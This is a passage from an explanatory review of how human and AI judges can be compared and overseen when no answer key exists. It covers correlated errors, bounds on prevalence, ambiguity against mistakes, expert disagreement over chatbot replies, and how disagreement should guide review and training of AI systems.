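This follows from the formula. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so modestly reducing correlation lowered false agreement by about one percentage point, and a less accurate partner could cancel that out. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so measuring how two models perform together is much more useful than choosing a partner by its family.

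The mass-mean probes reduced false agreement mainly by being more accurate, and their errors were no less correlated than those in the models' answers. After the researchers matched how often each said yes, false agreement was 9.1% with the probes and 13.3% with the models' answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term in the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%.

### What carries over to human overseers

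This study tested models that judged the same fixed claims. It did not include people, or models checking another model's writing, a case where Gorbett and colleagues think errors may overlap more. The formula, the limits and the floor are arithmetic, so they apply just as well to an AI and a person, but the measured rates apply less well. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, people's errors were less correlated with a model's than two models' errors were with each other.

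The floor may also be harder to use with people. Someone who sees a claim and its opposite close together will probably notice and give consistent answers. This hides errors that would have shown up as contradictions, without making the person more accurate. Asking the two questions weeks apart might help, but it would double the work.

The guarantee also requires each pair to contain exactly one true claim, as Gorbett and colleagues warn. A moderator might accept "this comment is offensive" one week and "this comment is not offensive" the next because the comment is ambiguous. If neither claim is clearly false, accepting both doesn't prove an error.

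### Replacing independence with a minimum accuracy

Latent class models also estimate prevalence, and an analyst can again drop the independence assumption by accepting a range instead of a single estimate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows how to do this when several AI models label the same items and their errors may be related in any way. Economists call narrowing an unknown quantity to a range "partial identification".

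With no assumption about accuracy, the models' answers reveal nothing about prevalence, because they might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive items get at least as many "yes" votes as negative ones doesn't help either, since that allows the two to get equally many. Chen and colleagues instead require a minimum sensitivity, a, and a minimum specificity, b, which researchers establish on items with known answers. If a model flags a share w of the items, the prevalence θ must satisfy

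1 − (1 − w)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with any limit below 0% or above 100% cut off there. The upper limit holds because the model flags at least a share a of the positives, so w is at least aθ. The lower limit follows in the same way from the items the model clears.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 chatbot responses. Experts had judged 65% of them toxic, and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Allowing for sampling error, GPT-4's sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%, which puts the prevalence between 47% and 74%. Two other models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, gave wider ranges that contained this one, so they did not narrow it. The pattern of agreement among the three models did not narrow it either.

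| Information available | Range for the share of toxic responses |
|---|---|
| Answers only, with no minimum accuracy | 0% to 100% |
| Number of models that flagged each response, and their average minimum accuracy | 31% to 79% |
| Each model's answers and minimum accuracy | 47% to 74% |

The method also works for people. Three human annotators labelled the same responses. If we ignore sampling error, their measured accuracies imply a range of 54% to 68%, compared with 50% to 71% for the three AI models.

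The minimums have to hold for the new items as well as the ones used to establish them. For instance, a fracture detector's minimum specificity, if established on ordinary children, could be badly wrong for children with brittle bones. This test used the same items for both, so its result is somewhat optimistic. If two judges' ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumed minimums must be false, although, as with Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms, this doesn't show which one.

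A range can also be correct but too wide to be useful. For another 28,194 responses, Chen and colleagues knew only how many models had flagged each one, and their range for the toxic share was 55% to 100%. The models flagged 61.6% of the responses on average. With an average sensitivity of 60.1%, they would have flagged about that share if every response were toxic, so the data could not rule that out.

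Rare positives cause a similar problem. Suppose the earlier AI, which flagged 10,800 of 100,000 messages, is known to have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% each. The true number of threats was 1,000, but these figures are consistent with any number from about 900 to 12,000. If testing showed only that the specificity was at least 89%, the lower limit would fall to zero, and the school could not be sure that there were any threats.

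## How can an ambiguous case or a difference in standards be told from a mistake?

The bounds in the last section assume that every case has a right answer. To tell whether a disputed case has one, an overseer needs more information than the two answers.

A few checks may help. Other people can judge the same case, or the same person can judge it again after enough time to forget the first answer. Someone can also rewrite the instructions to see whether the disagreement disappears, or each judge can read the other's reasons and decide whether to stand by their own answer. The table shows roughly what to expect from each check.

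| Check | Slip | Hard case with a right answer | Ambiguous case | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others judge the case | Nearly all agree | They split | They split | They split, usually along the same lines each time |
| Same person judges it again | Answer usually changes | Answer may change | Answer may change | Answer stays the same |
| Clearer instructions | Little effect | Little effect | Often settle it | Settle it if people accept the new rule |
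| Judges see each other's reasons | One withdraws the answer | Good reasons win people over | People accept both answers | People keep their own answers |

Disagreement between people, or between one person's repeated judgments, doesn't show whether a case is ambiguous or just hard. Radiologists may disagree about whether the bone in a blurred X-ray is broken, and one radiologist may change their mind from week to week, even though the question has a right answer.

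### Fourteen political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues tried two of these checks on a large scale. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, or whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. They drew 100 texts at random from each study, and 13 AI models labelled them all. The three researchers, who are doctoral students, also labelled every text, working separately and without discussing difficult ones. The people and the models followed the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

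The people agreed much more on some tasks than on others. Two of them gave the same label 99% of the time when labeling attacks in campaign messages (an alpha of 0.87). They matched only 53% of the time, no better than chance, on whether parliamentary speeches used emotive language. One reason may be that politicians routinely thank and compliment each other, and the codebook had no rule on whether such courtesies count as emotive.

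The models agreed more with people in studies where people agreed more with each other. In the seven studies with the higher human alphas, the average was 0.61 between two people and 0.47 to 0.64 between a person and each model, except for the oldest model, which did worse. In the other seven, the average was 0.28 between two people and 0.29 to 0.44 between a person and each of the same models.

The researchers then held out one person at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. The table shows how often, on average, a model matched the held-out person.

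| | Other two people agree | Other two people split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable studies | 89% | 66% |
| Seven less reliable studies | 81% | 65% |

The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that people labeled differently. In the more reliable studies, two randomly drawn models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when all three people agreed and 25% of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the text or the codebook, not from errors specific to the models.

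### Hard or ambiguous?

The same figures could arise even if every text had a right answer. Suppose that 80% of texts are easy, and everyone, human or AI, labels them correctly 97% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and everyone labels them correctly 60% of the time. If errors are otherwise independent, a model would match the held-out person on 89% of texts when the other two people agree and on 66% when they disagree. These are the figures for the more reliable studies. Two people would disagree on 14% of texts, and in the actual studies they disagreed on 13%.

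The calculation is the same if the hard texts have no right answer and 60% of readers prefer one of two defensible readings, so counting who agreed with whom can't distinguish these possibilities.

In these results, a recent model disagrees with a given person about as often as another person does, so a mismatch with one person's label is weak evidence that the model in particular is wrong. This is true whether the text is ambiguous or just hard.

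Even this depends on how the people prepared. Research teams that label texts usually train together, label a trial batch and discuss their differences. The three researchers skipped all of this because it would have given them information the models lacked. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often, so a model that matches them might not match a trained team.

To see whether expertise would help, the researchers recruited five political scientists with doctorates, two for the climate task and three for a task on World Bank loan conditions. For each task, the experts labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second. The researchers' own agreement rates were identical. So the disputed texts were difficult for experts as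 well as beginners. But the test covered only 40 texts, and the experts followed the same short codebooks, so they may have disagreed because the codebooks were vague.

It also matters whether the people labelling the texts are careful. Online workers who labelled the same 40 texts agreed with each other only 60% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 66% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Across all 14 studies, the workers did disagree more on the texts where the models disagreed. But they disagreed so often on the other texts that a disagreement between two workers is poor evidence that a text is ambiguous.

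### Does a model waver on the same cases?

Most teams use one model, not 13, and would benefit if its uncertainty showed which cases divide people. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text, using a setting that lets answers vary, and recorded whether each model's label ever changed.

| Model | Changed its label when people agreed | Changed its label when people split |
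|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% |

The difference could be due to chance for the last two models in the table and for two others not shown. Even the best signal, GPT-OSS changing its label, is rough. People split on 28% of all the texts and on a little under 60% of those where GPT-OSS changed its label. GPT-OSS also gave the same label all ten times on most of the texts that divided people. Gemma 3 almost never changed its label, so we can learn very little about a text from its consistency.

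Rewording the prompt worked for more of the models. The researchers ran each text with 64 versions of the prompt, leaving out different parts of the instructions. Six of the seven models changed their labels significantly more on texts that people disagreed about, and Mistral was again the exception.

Simple features of the writing were much less informative. The researchers tested six, including rare words, negation and vague pronouns, and found only that people disagreed more about longer texts. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to a particular rule. For example, a delegate from the Maldives said that climate change threatened "the very survival of our people". The sentence is clear, but the codebook left unclear whether a threat to survival counts as a security threat.

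### Rewriting the instructions

If a vague rule causes a disagreement, a better rule should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by having coders classify documents from Cold War crises as mainly about an opponent's politics or mainly about military matters. After one of the researchers rewrote the codebook, agreement among the three human coders, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

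That is a large improvement, but the same three people were relabelling the same texts, and one of them had written the new rules. A separate test with online workers avoids both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 22 workers to the old or the new codebook, and all of them labelled the same 20 texts. The chance that two workers disagreed fell from 42% with the old codebook to 29% with the new one. Their agreement with the three researchers rose from 60% to 66%, which could be due to chance. The test was small, but the fall in disagreement suggests that the new codebook helped.

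It is less clear which part of the new version helped. The two versions printed in the paper's appendix have the same definition and rules, but the new one adds four sample passages, two political and two military. If people used these versions, the improvement came from the examples.

More agreement doesn't mean the new labels are right. A rule to answer "no" when in doubt would also increase agreement, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can make the labels less valid. But with the new codebook, the three researchers disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with each other, which suggests they hadn't merely settled on a private reading of the rules.

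### A range for cases with no answer

Some texts remain ambiguous however good the codebook is. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving these undecided and reporting a range. If a study measures the share of texts that are positive, then

share of clear positives ≤ result ≤ share of clear positives + share of ambiguous texts.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are ambiguous and that 200 of the other 900 are clearly offensive. The share of offensive comments is then between 20% and 30%, depending on how many of the ambiguous comments are counted as offensive. There is no true figure within this range, whereas the ranges that Chen and colleagues calculate contain a true but unknown figure.

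Checking every comment for ambiguity would take too long, so the researchers use disagreement among AI models as a stand-in and correct it with a random sample that people have read:

ambiguous share = share the models mark as ambiguous + average of (people's verdict − models' verdict) in the sample,

where a verdict is 1 for ambiguous and 0 for clear. If the models mark 15% of comments as ambiguous, but the sample shows that this is five percentage points too high, the estimate is 10%. Calling clear texts ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary. Missing ambiguous texts can make it too narrow, so the researchers advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reader can't rule out a defensible alternative.

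The three researchers applied the method to 4,525 passages on climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security issue, and that small island states were less likely to. The researchers read 200 of the passages, chosen at random, and one of them decided any that were in doubt. They classed only 24 (12%) as ambiguous, but different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Two standard methods gave much more precise estimates, but only because they assume that every passage has one right label.

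### Asking people to reconsider

Reading someone's reasons can expose a mistake that collecting another vote would not. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built a dataset called VariErr around this idea in 2024. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each one made sense. A label is probably a mistake if the person who gave it later rejects it, but may be a legitimate difference if that person still accepts it.

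This needs no answer key, and it can tell a mistake from a defensible reading even when only one person holds that reading. But people can stand by their mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that Venus is farther from the Sun than Earth is will find their reasoning just as convincing two months later.

Chew and colleagues used VariErr to compare two ideas of what a right answer is. In the first, each item has one true label for everyone, and people miss it because the item is difficult, because they have some consistent bias, or because they were tired or distracted. In the second, each person has their own true label for the item:

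person's true label = shared meaning + personal reading.

On this view, a label is a mistake only when it doesn't express the person's own reading. The researchers used the label that the four people most often judged to make sense as the shared truth, and each person's later verdict on their own work as the individual truth. The table converts the researchers' published odds into rough error rates for a typical person and a typical pair of sentences.

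| What counts as an error | Clear items | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the group's preferred label | 6% | 35% |
| Rejecting one's own label and reason later | 8% | 6% |

So ambiguity predicts many more errors if there is a single truth for everyone, but slightly fewer if each person has their own. Chew and colleagues suggest that people found their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

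That may be right, but part of the contrast follows from the definitions. The researchers called an item ambiguous if people had accepted more than one label for it. If someone gives an unusual label and later stands by it, the item therefore counts as ambiguous. An unusual label on a "clear" item must be one that the person who gave it later rejected. Whatever people were thinking, this makes the unusual labels they reject more likely to fall on clear items, and the ones they stand by more likely to fall on ambiguous items.

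Chew and colleagues also propose a way to decide which idea of truth suits a task. They measure how much the acceptance of a label depends on the item, who wrote the label, who is judging it, and the particular pairing of the two people. If there is one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some confuse everyone. If people have their own truths, much more should come from the writers and from pairs of people who consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning.

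| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Writer | 0.02 |

The results look more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that individual truths describe this task better. Their formal test for individual truths requires the variances for writers and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items, but here they are much smaller. The largest variance is for judges, which shows that some people were stricter than others when reviewing labels. A strict reviewer may have a different standard for a good explanation but the same view of the sentences. There were also only four people, and as Chew and colleagues point out, two people might consistently accept each other's reasons because they share a bad habit.

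### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Differences in standards are easier to see when experts explain their ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate four chatbots' replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Each chatbot answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. They then independently rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

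The main statistic was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. Researchers often call values below 0.40 poor, and the eight values here ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The table shows each psychiatrist's average rating for five of the qualities.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
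| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 means none) | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was worst for replies about suicide and self-harm, but in their detailed results it was marginally higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The average deviation between the psychiatrists was 0.60 points for both hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the lowest. The 0.14-point gap between suicidal thoughts and the attention disorder is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest on a five-point scale.

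The ratings for boundaries look most like a difference in standards. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. This difference also explains the negative alpha, because two people who use different parts of the scale disagree more than expected by chance.

In interviews, C said that a reply deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which the rating guide defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought that. Adjusting for C's usual strictness wouldn't help either, because a rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 provides almost no information about which replies are better.

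The rating guide may have contributed to this disagreement. Under the guide, a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care where needed. A reply that never mentions being an AI but sensibly tells the user to see a doctor fits half of each description. One more sentence in the guide could have brought the scores much closer together, though A and C would probably still have disagreed about what a chatbot should say.

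Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have resolved the disagreements. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task but had different clinical philosophies. A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. Discussion can't produce a correct answer where none exists, and as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Longer training might only have taught the psychiatrists to conform.

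This argument is stronger for some qualities than for others. Whether a chatbot should always announce that it is an AI is largely a question of values, while the likelihood of harm is a prediction. On the rating guide, a 3 means a 21% to 50% chance that the user will act on harmful advice, and a 4 means a 1% to 20% chance. Two psychiatrists who give these ratings to the same reply may be imagining different users. If they have the same user in mind, at least one of them is wrong, though nobody can find out which.

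The harm ratings also don't clearly support the paper's description of C as the strictest judge. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high harm scores as a sign of greater concern, but on the printed guide a 5 means no harm. If the scores follow that guide, C thought the replies were safer than A and B did, but less adequate as support.

Three people are too few to represent a profession. Each also rated every reply only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. C's ratings for boundaries are too regular to be explained by inconsistency, but it could explain some of the disagreement about other qualities. Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The three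 were therefore probably not an unusual group, but a poll alone can't show whether people split over values or because the replies were hard to judge.

### Scoring an AI on disputed cases

When people disagree for good reasons, a score based on the majority's label can mislead. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and the researchers kept all three labels. They found that AI models made more errors on comments that divided the annotators.

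Some measured error is inevitable when annotators disagree. If two annotators call a comment sexist and a third doesn't, a model that agrees with the third is marked wrong. A model that copied a randomly chosen annotator on each comment would have an error rate of zero on unanimous comments and 33% on disputed ones, even though each of its answers would match a native speaker's.

Errors that consistently go in one direction suggest that a model has a different standard. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and smaller models trained on the annotators' labels had fairly similar overall scores, but they made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, including religious advice about modest clothing, while the smaller models missed sexism that was implicit or that told women how to behave. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism,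 it flagged fewer comments, but still too many.

The two main alternatives to scoring against the majority are soft labels and perspectivist models. A soft label records the split, so a comment that two of three annotators call sexist has a target of 67%. A perspectivist model predicts each annotator's answer separately. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that training on soft labels brought the smaller models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither approach reliably identified which comments were disputed.

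The scoring method can change which system looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, where six people had labelled each tweet. The team that came first when the organisers scored answers against the majority label came only 14th to 16th when they scored them against the full split of the six labels.

Soft labels record mistakes as if they were opinions. If three people each mislabel 5% of clear comments, about 14% of those comments will have at least one wrong label, and a model trained on these labels will treat them as partly disputed. Ideally, researchers would first remove the mistakes, for example by asking people to review their own labels, as VariErr did, and keep only the differences that people stand by.

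### What a latent class model does when there is no single truth

If people judge by different standards, a latent class model with two classes still assigns a "true" answer to every case, usually the one that follows from the more common standard.

Suppose three people judge comments and never make a slip. They all agree on 80% of the comments. The other 20% are borderline, and two lenient people clear them all while one strict person flags them all. The lenient pair agree with each other 100% of the time and with the strict person 80% of the time. The formula for recovering accuracies from agreement rates then gives the lenient people an accuracy of 100% and the strict person 80%. If the panel had two strict people and one lenient one, all applying the same standards as before, the strict people would score 100% and the lenient one 80%.

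Ambiguity causes a different problem, because the formula counts it as error. If all three people toss a coin on the borderline comments, each pair agrees 90% of the time, and the formula estimates that each person is wrong on about 5% of all comments, even though none of them has made a mistake. An analyst could add a third class for ambiguous comments, but the model still wouldn't show whether people split on them because there is no right answer or because the right answer is hard to find.

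### Should there be one right answer?

The best reason to keep one right answer is that many questions have one. A student either intends to attack a school or doesn't, even if reviewers disagree about the student's message. If any split among people excused an AI's answer, its developer could dismiss real errors on the cases that people find hardest. An overseer also has to act. A moderator must either leave a comment up or remove it, however reviewers split, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone.

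When people disagree about the rule itself, calling the majority's answer "right" adopts the majority's standard without saying so. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice for this reason. Strict rules about a chatbot's boundaries might discourage people who can't easily get other support, while looser ones might lead some users to rely on a chatbot too much. Psychiatrists' ratings can't show which is worse, and patients may have their own views.

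One compromise is to choose the standard first and then look for mistakes. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping ratings from different approaches separate. A rating can then be shown to be wrong, at least by the rater's own standard. If C's rule is that a good reply must say it comes from an AI, and C gives a 4 to a reply that doesn't, anyone can see the mistake without agreeing with the rule.

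## How should oversight use disagreement where no answer key exists?

An overseer who disagrees with an AI can review the case, lower the AI's score, or train the AI to give the overseer's answer. Review is worthwhile if mistakes, whoever made them, are more common in disputed cases than in other cases. Scoring and training also depend on the overseer being right, or at least right more often than the AI.

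### Counting every disagreement against the AI

In the example with 200 messages, the AI alone was wrong on 16, the overseer alone on eight, and both on six. Training the AI to copy the overseer on every message would fix 16 mistakes, add eight new ones and leave the six they share. The AI would then make 14 mistakes, as many as the overseer, down from the 22 it started with.

An AI that is more accurate than its overseer would get worse by copying the overseer's labels. Suppose that on 1,000 messages the AI makes 20 mistakes, the overseer makes 200, and they share four. Copying the overseer would fix 16 of the AI's mistakes and add 196. In both examples, the AI's score against the overseer's labels would rise to 100%, so nobody could tell from the score whether the AI had improved or got worse.

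Training rarely produces a perfect copy of the overseer because random slips are hard to learn, as Burns and colleagues found. But an AI can learn an overseer's habits, such as clearing every threat phrased as a joke. More labels from the same overseer would help the AI ignore the slips, but also learn the habits more thoroughly.

Scoring can do similar damage without any training. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an AI using labels from an overseer who is wrong in 20% of cases.

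| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong on the same cases as the overseer | 12% | 1% |
| Disagrees with the overseer | 11% | 23% |

A developer who chose the version with fewer disagreements would pick A, which makes three times as many mistakes.

A team can avoid this by leaving disputed cases out of scoring and training until someone settles them, and by reporting a range where cases are ambiguous. Training only on the agreed cases is safer than treating the overseer as always right, but it still reinforces any mistakes the AI and the overseer share.

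### How well disagreement finds mistakes

For review, disagreement only has to point to the right cases. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap version in which a second AI model reads the first model's answer but doesn't write one of its own. They measure how surprising the second model finds the answer:

surprise = exp(−average of log p),

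where p is the probability that the second model gives to each successive piece of the answer. When asked what year the US entered the Second World War, for example, Llama 3 8B confidently answered 1942. The second model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave that answer a low probability. (The right answer is 1941.)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scores would get 0.5. The second model didn't have to be much stronger, since the difference in ability between the two models had almost no relationship to how well the method worked on this test.

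To see what these figures mean for a reviewer, suppose a tenth of answers are wrong, the scores for right and wrong answers follow separate bell curves of the same width, and the reviewer can check a tenth of the answers.

| How the reviewer chooses | AUROC | Share of mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 10% |
| First model's own uncertainty | 0.59 | 16% |
| Second model's surprise, average pair | 0.73 | 29% |
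| Second model's surprise, best of the pairs published in the main results | 0.90 | 55% |

So an average pair would find nearly three times as many mistakes, but would still miss most mistakes. The method also works less well on some tasks. On trivia questions with a passage to read, Qwen's surprise scored 0.77, while Llama 3 8B's uncertainty about its own answers scored 0.89. These models are all small and old by current standards. Surprise also won't reveal a mistake that the second model would make itself.

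### Hard cases or poor judgement?

Even when mistakes are more common among disputed cases, the disagreement may only show that those cases are hard. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested this with 928 forecasts of how the prices of shares and other assets would change over about three months. Seven AI advisers, all built on Google's Gemini models, contributed to every forecast, each from a different investment perspective. Ramdowar averaged their predictions, measured how far apart they were, and compared the average with the actual price change. The table also gives the error of a rule that always predicts no change.

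| Disagreement among the advisers | Advisers' average error (percentage points) | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second quarter | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

The last column shows that the error of the rule, which uses no judgement, rose with disagreement as much as the advisers' error did. Disagreement was therefore not good evidence that the advisers' judgement was poor. They disagreed more about assets whose prices had been volatile, and that volatility was visible to anyone in the price history. Keeping the quarter of forecasts with the lowest past volatility gave an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement. However, that advantage almost vanished when Ramdowar left out one of the four batches of forecasts.

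Agreement about whether a price would rise or fall was no more reliable a guide. When at least six advisers agreed on the direction, their average forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when Ramdowar used the direction most advisers chose instead of the average's, accuracy in the cases with less agreement rose to 54%, and the apparent benefit of agreement disappeared.

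This was a difficult test for disagreement to pass. The advisers did no better overall than the no-change rule, so they had little good judgement for agreement to reveal. Half of their average forecasts were also within 3.2 points of zero, so the errors of those forecasts had to be nearly the same as the no-change rule's. Disagreement might be more informative with skilled advisers. Still, the study shows why a rise in error isn't enough to prove that disagreement marks poor judgement. The same doubt applies to Gorbett and Jana's result, since the answers a second model rates as unlikely may mostly be answers to hard questions.

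Harder cases lead to more disputes, which is a bigger problem for scoring AIs than for choosing cases to review. Hard cases can be worth reviewing if the reviewer is better at them than the AI, though no reviewer can look up an answer that doesn't exist yet, such as next quarter's share price. But if the overseer scores AIs by how often their answers are disputed, an AI that receives harder cases will score worse than one with equally good judgement that receives easier cases.

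### The largest disagreement may not be worth resolving

Suppose an AI rates several aspects of a research paper, and a person has time to check only a few of its ratings. It seems natural to check the aspects on which the AI and people usually differ most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, show why this can waste the person's time. If the overall verdict depends on the ratings in a simple linear way, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

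β² × V.

Here V is how much the person's rating still varies once we know the AI's ratings, and β is how much the verdict changes for each point of that remaining variation. The formula does not include the size of the gap between the two ratings.

An invented example shows why. On clarity, the AI always rates papers two points higher than people do. On evidence, it gives every paper a 7, while people give 6, 7 or 8 equally often. On future work, it gives every paper a 6, while people give 4, 6 or 8.

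| Aspect | Average gap | V | β | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evidence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Future work | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The gap between the AI's ratings and people's is largest for clarity, but once we know about it, we can subtract two points from the AI's rating without asking anyone. The gap for evidence is the smallest but the most useful to resolve, because the AI's rating doesn't help predict a person's, and the evidence affects the verdict.

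Tan and colleagues applied the method to up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using ten aspects and three inexpensive AI models. With human ratings for three aspects, they predicted a paper's average review score almost as accurately as with all ten. Choosing aspects by the size of the disagreement did substantially worse. The rule picked the same aspects for every paper, so in this case a team could have chosen them once in advance.

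The results are probably optimistic, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers never rated the ten aspects, so an AI model inferred their ratings from the written reviews. Those ratings probably match the final scores more closely than separate ratings would. The method also treats human ratings as the truth. It finds the questions that best predict the reviewers' verdict, which can save them time but doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

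### When overseers let mistakes stand

Disagreement is informative only if overseers are willing to disagree. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's arguments corrected fewer of its mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested overseers' willingness to disagree in a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong because the exercise deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked the teachers for their own marks.

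When the score was too harsh, teachers' marks were further from the right one if they thought an AI had given the score. The researchers put the difference at 22%, but the exact figure depends on statistical adjustments. The raw averages were about 1.4 points from the right mark with the human label and 1.6 with the AI label, a difference of 14%. When the score was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

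The mistakes should have been easy to catch, because the page stated which of the student's five answers were correct. Yet even teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score were well over a point from the right mark on average. Seeing any score first may have pulled them towards it, though the experiment had no group that marked without seeing one. If a teacher leaves a wrong score alone, a record of disagreements will show it as agreement between the AI and its overseer.

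Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was. But the teachers answered questions about this after marking, and someone who has just accepted an AI's score has a reason to describe the AI as competent.

Showing people that parts of an AI system disagree may not make them more careful either. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source alone. Showing these separate conclusions made people more likely to follow the advice when the two matched, whether or not the advice was right, but had no effect when they conflicted.

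The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations. Ignoring the conflict therefore did no harm here, but people were wrong to treat agreement as evidence. In most real systems, a conflict would probably be a useful warning, and people who ignored it would miss errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the AI's reliability.

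A general warning may help a little. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who received information about the AI's errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who didn't receive it. But people who notice an error may not correct it. Overseers can guard against errors more dependably by recording their own answer before they see the AI's.

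### Settling disputes and sampling agreements

A third judge who hasn't seen the other two answers can help settle a dispute. In the example with 200 messages, the AI is wrong in two thirds of disputes. Suppose a third judge is right on 85% of disputed messages, whichever side made the mistake. The chance that the AI is wrong rises to 92% if this judge agrees with the overseer and falls to 26% if the judge agrees with the AI. A judge who tends to make the same mistakes as either side would change these odds much less.

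Whoever makes the final decision should not know which answer came from the AI. Ideally, they should not know that the case is disputed either, since they would then know that somebody made a mistake. Mixing in a random sample of cases where the AI and overseer agreed hides which cases are disputed and also reveals some of the errors that both made.

The best mixture depends on the purpose. Suppose a team has 10,000 messages with the same error rates as the original 200. The AI and the overseer disagree on 1,200 and agree on 8,800, and the team can review 600. If it reviews 300 of each and its reviewers are always right, it should find that the AI is wrong in about 67% of the disputes and 3.4% of the agreements. The AI's error rate is then

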